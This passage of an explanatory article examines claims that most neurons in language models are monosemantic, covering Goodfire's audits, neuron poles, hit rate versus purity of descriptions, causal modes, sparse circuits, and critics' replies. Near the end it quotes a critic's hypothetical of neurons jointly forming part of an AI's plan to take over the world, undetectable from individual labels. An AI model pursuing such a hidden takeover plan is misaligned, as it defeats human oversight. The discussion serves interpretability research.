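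It seems to conflict with the automated scores of Zimmermann and colleagues, which ranked the original InceptionV1 as the most interpretable of 835 models. However, those scores depend only on how alike a unit's top images look. A unit that responds to V shapes could have a simple description and still score poorly, because its top images could include things that look as different as a fox and a pool table.

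### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These are Goodfire's own estimates, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit. Units in many recent language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and multiply them after applying a smooth relative of ReLU to the first:

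a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2, it is about −5.7. If g is −5, the activation is close to zero for either value of u. A strongly negative activation affects later layers as much as a strongly positive one, but in the opposite direction, so a unit's positive and negative activations can have different functions.

The 90% is therefore the share of poles with one main job, not the share of *units* with one meaning. If a unit's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9² = 81% of units, and the two jobs could still be unrelated.

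The figure also depends on how far down the activation range one looks, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. The weak activations of a unit for the *Titanic* include stories about other voyages and steam engines, and those of a unit for Donald Trump include MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata counts these as related. In the small samples he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures. He adds that he doesn't think a single score is very important and put one back because early reviewers wanted it.

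The most quoted comparison concerns GPT-2 XL. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of the model's units interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have just one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The larger problem is that the two figures measure different things. The 2023 project used the simulation scores described earlier, whereas the new figure counts units that seem to have one main meaning. A unit for towns could have one main meaning but score poorly in simulation if nobody could predict which towns activate it most. A unit with two meanings could still score well if its explanation listed both.

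The tools also improved, so some of the increase is probably real. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 procedure could show how much. Comparing the 1.7% with the 90% makes even less sense because the models differ too, and thezvi, who thinks the work is good, objects to treating the two numbers as a like-for-like improvement.

### Descriptions that are too broad

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He mainly objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

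The Llama neuron mentioned earlier shows how much this matters. Its three descriptions range from the town name "Rolla" to towns in general. Liu and colleagues could count three concepts, while Cammarata would presumably count one main function with offshoots, even if they agreed about every activation.

The argument for counting more units as monosemantic is that people may lack the concept that a seemingly polysemantic unit tracks. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. The unit responds more when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic. *polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes a similar point about the word "gate", which might seem to have two meanings to people whose language distinguishes pedestrian gates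 from vehicle gates.

Both examples are fair, but entropy is useful in physics because it lets physicists predict things they couldn't predict from a list of its known effects. A phrase that only covers everything on a list doesn't help anyone predict anything new. "Physical objects" covers cats and cars, but it would also cover nearly any other pair of things that a unit in an image network might respond to.

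Hit rate and purity show the difference. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 100 cats and 100 cars, all with a visible V, and 800 other V shapes. Here is how the two labels would score on two possible units:

| What the unit fires on | "Cats or cars": hit rate, purity | "V shapes": hit rate, purity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cats and cars | 100%, 100% | 20%, 100% |
| Every V shape | 100%, 20% | 100%, 100% |

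If the unit fires only on cats and cars, the V label still has perfect purity, because everything that activates the unit contains a V. Broadening a description can never lower its purity. The hit rate shows that the label is too broad, because the unit fires on only one in five V shapes. A researcher who looks only at inputs that activate the unit will miss this.

A unifying description therefore has to predict, on new inputs, a response to things that are missing from the list but fit the description, such as the pool table, and no response to things on the list that lack the common property, such as the round-faced cat. The researcher has to fix the description first, and people who haven't seen the activations should decide which inputs fit it. Otherwise "V shape" can be interpreted loosely enough to include a bullet train and strictly enough to exclude a dobermann, just to match the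 activations.

Cammarata describes a unit that would suit this test well. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led to "pr" again. This interpretation is much more specific than "various kinds of text", and it can be tested. In Base64, "product" becomes cHJvZHVjdA== and "/product" becomes L3Byb2R1Y3Q=. A unit that responds to "pr" words however they are written should fire on both, while one that has learned only that "cHJ" often accompanies such words should fire only on the first.

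### Predicting when a unit will fire

Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its groups of units. The study found that most of a unit's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

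This is a reasonable argument for interpreting strong activations first. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an average can hide serious damage to something rare, as it did when removing one unit from a scene classifier lowered its score on youth hostels by 23 points.

Tigges and colleagues assessed how many functions a unit has by tracing which earlier components drive it in a given context and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes". Most units had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado unit with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

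Modes partly address Nanda's point, because they don't depend on finding one word for everything that activates a unit. Applying the method to 4e:55 would mean checking whether cats and cars activate the unit through the same earlier units, perhaps ones for slanted edges that meet at a point. If cats activated it through eye and ear detectors and cars through headlight and windscreen detectors, the unit would have two modes even though both pictures contain a V. Someone still has to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode, and weighting modes by their effect makes rare ones easy to dismiss.

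Research agents, which are language models that can run experiments, then wrote a description of each unit. A separate model used these descriptions to predict whether a unit would fire on a given passage, and was right 95% of the time "vs random text". How informative this accuracy is depends on the share of passages that activate the unit. If half do, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but a model could reach 95% without using the description by always answering "no" if only one in twenty does.

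Even with an equal mix, random examples are an easy comparison. If the unit above that fires only on cats and cars were wrongly labeled "V shapes", a judge using that label would still be about 96% accurate on a test with equal numbers of photographs that activate the unit and random ones that don't. The judge would be right about every photograph that activates the unit and wrong about only 8.2% of the others, because 800 of the 9,800 silent photographs show V shapes. Yet the unit doesn't fire on 80% of the photographs that fit the label. For the Colorado unit, passages about Utah or skiing in the Alps would make a better test than random text.

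Tigges and colleagues also tested the descriptions more strictly in two ways. First, they used them to simulate a unit's strong activations token by token, replaced the real activations in the model with the simulated ones, and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the unit this reversed. The simulation achieved 73% of the largest possible reversal. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be reversed, the simulation would reverse about 0.006. A description that was much too broad should do badly on this test, because it would predict activations where there are none. Second, the agents wrote texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which confirms what can activate a unit but gives little evidence about what else does.

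### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Other groups have found ordinary units harder to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model designed so that only a few units can be active at once. For each of 100 random units, a language model wrote a description from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to separate ten passages that activated the unit from ten that didn't, so chance was 50%. Accuracy was 87% for the sparse model, a reported 43% relative improvement over a comparable dense model, which implies about 61% for the dense model's ordinary units. A small model wrote each description in a single attempt, and agents that run experiments might have done better.

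*DUNE* (2026) splits the units of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, into narrower subunits. One example unit responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. Another responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93 in the study's automated evaluation, so a unit can look mixed even when a single description of it scores highly. These are selected examples, though, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower units.

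Units look less polysemantic when judged by their outputs. Each of these units multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation after the nonlinearity, then adds the result to the running total that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated cases, when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automated description based on the unit's activations didn't mention "John".

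They report that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not imply that 99% of units have one meaning. A unit's positive and negative activations add opposite lists of numbers, so it could contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, but never both together.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested whether such units are useful for detecting harmful text. They chose units by what activates them and what they contribute. The units generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the interpretations were accurate enough to pick out useful units, but this doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning.

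### Sparse circuits and single meanings

The comparison between neurons and SAE features by Arora and colleagues, described at the start, is often read as support for the same view. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. A circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

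where the units left out keep their average activations. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.9 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 0.975. A good circuit should also matter when it is missing, so the researchers averaged the circuit's own units and checked that the preference fell to nearly nothing.

The researchers chose units by estimating each one's influence. With the usual estimation method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when estimating influence, eliminated the difference. The final scores came from the original model, so the approximation can't have inflated them. The researchers also found supporting results in two Gemma 2 models.

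They then tested the model on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. This is better evidence for interpretations than the result on verbs because it connects particular neurons to a particular step.

A unit can belong to sparse circuits and still have more than one meaning. If 4e:55 belonged to one small circuit for recognising cats and another for recognising cars, both circuits would be sparse, but the unit would serve two purposes. This could easily be common. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of these neurons. If it had 10,000 behaviours and each relied on 200 neurons, the average neuron would take part in more than four behaviours. Those behaviours might be closely related or have nothing in common, and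 we can't determine which by measuring the size of each circuit.

Conversely, a behaviour might depend on thousands of units that each have one clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but those units generally represented related concepts.

No one has shown that every behaviour depends on only a few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what they should do. In one case, the model largely kept its prediction after the researchers removed all the neurons in six layers except six neurons and four others that are always on. But many prompts remained unexplained, either because the search missed the relevant neurons or because no small group was responsible.

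### Rare inputs and combinations

Some critics would still object even if the 90% figure were correct. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers can understand some of what a unit does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a unit for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks. Correct labels for the two individual units would not reveal that plan.

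According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata was estimating how many units would make sense to someone who studied them, and knowing what units respond to is only part of knowing how they work together.

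testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies to both Goodfire texts that the answer depends on which prompts one uses. People want to interpret language models partly to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. A random sample of ordinary text contains few such situations, so a unit can look as if it has one job there and do something else on the inputs that matter most. The three unrelated labels for BERT's neuron 221 came from nothing more exotic than a change from Wikipedia to novels and Quora.
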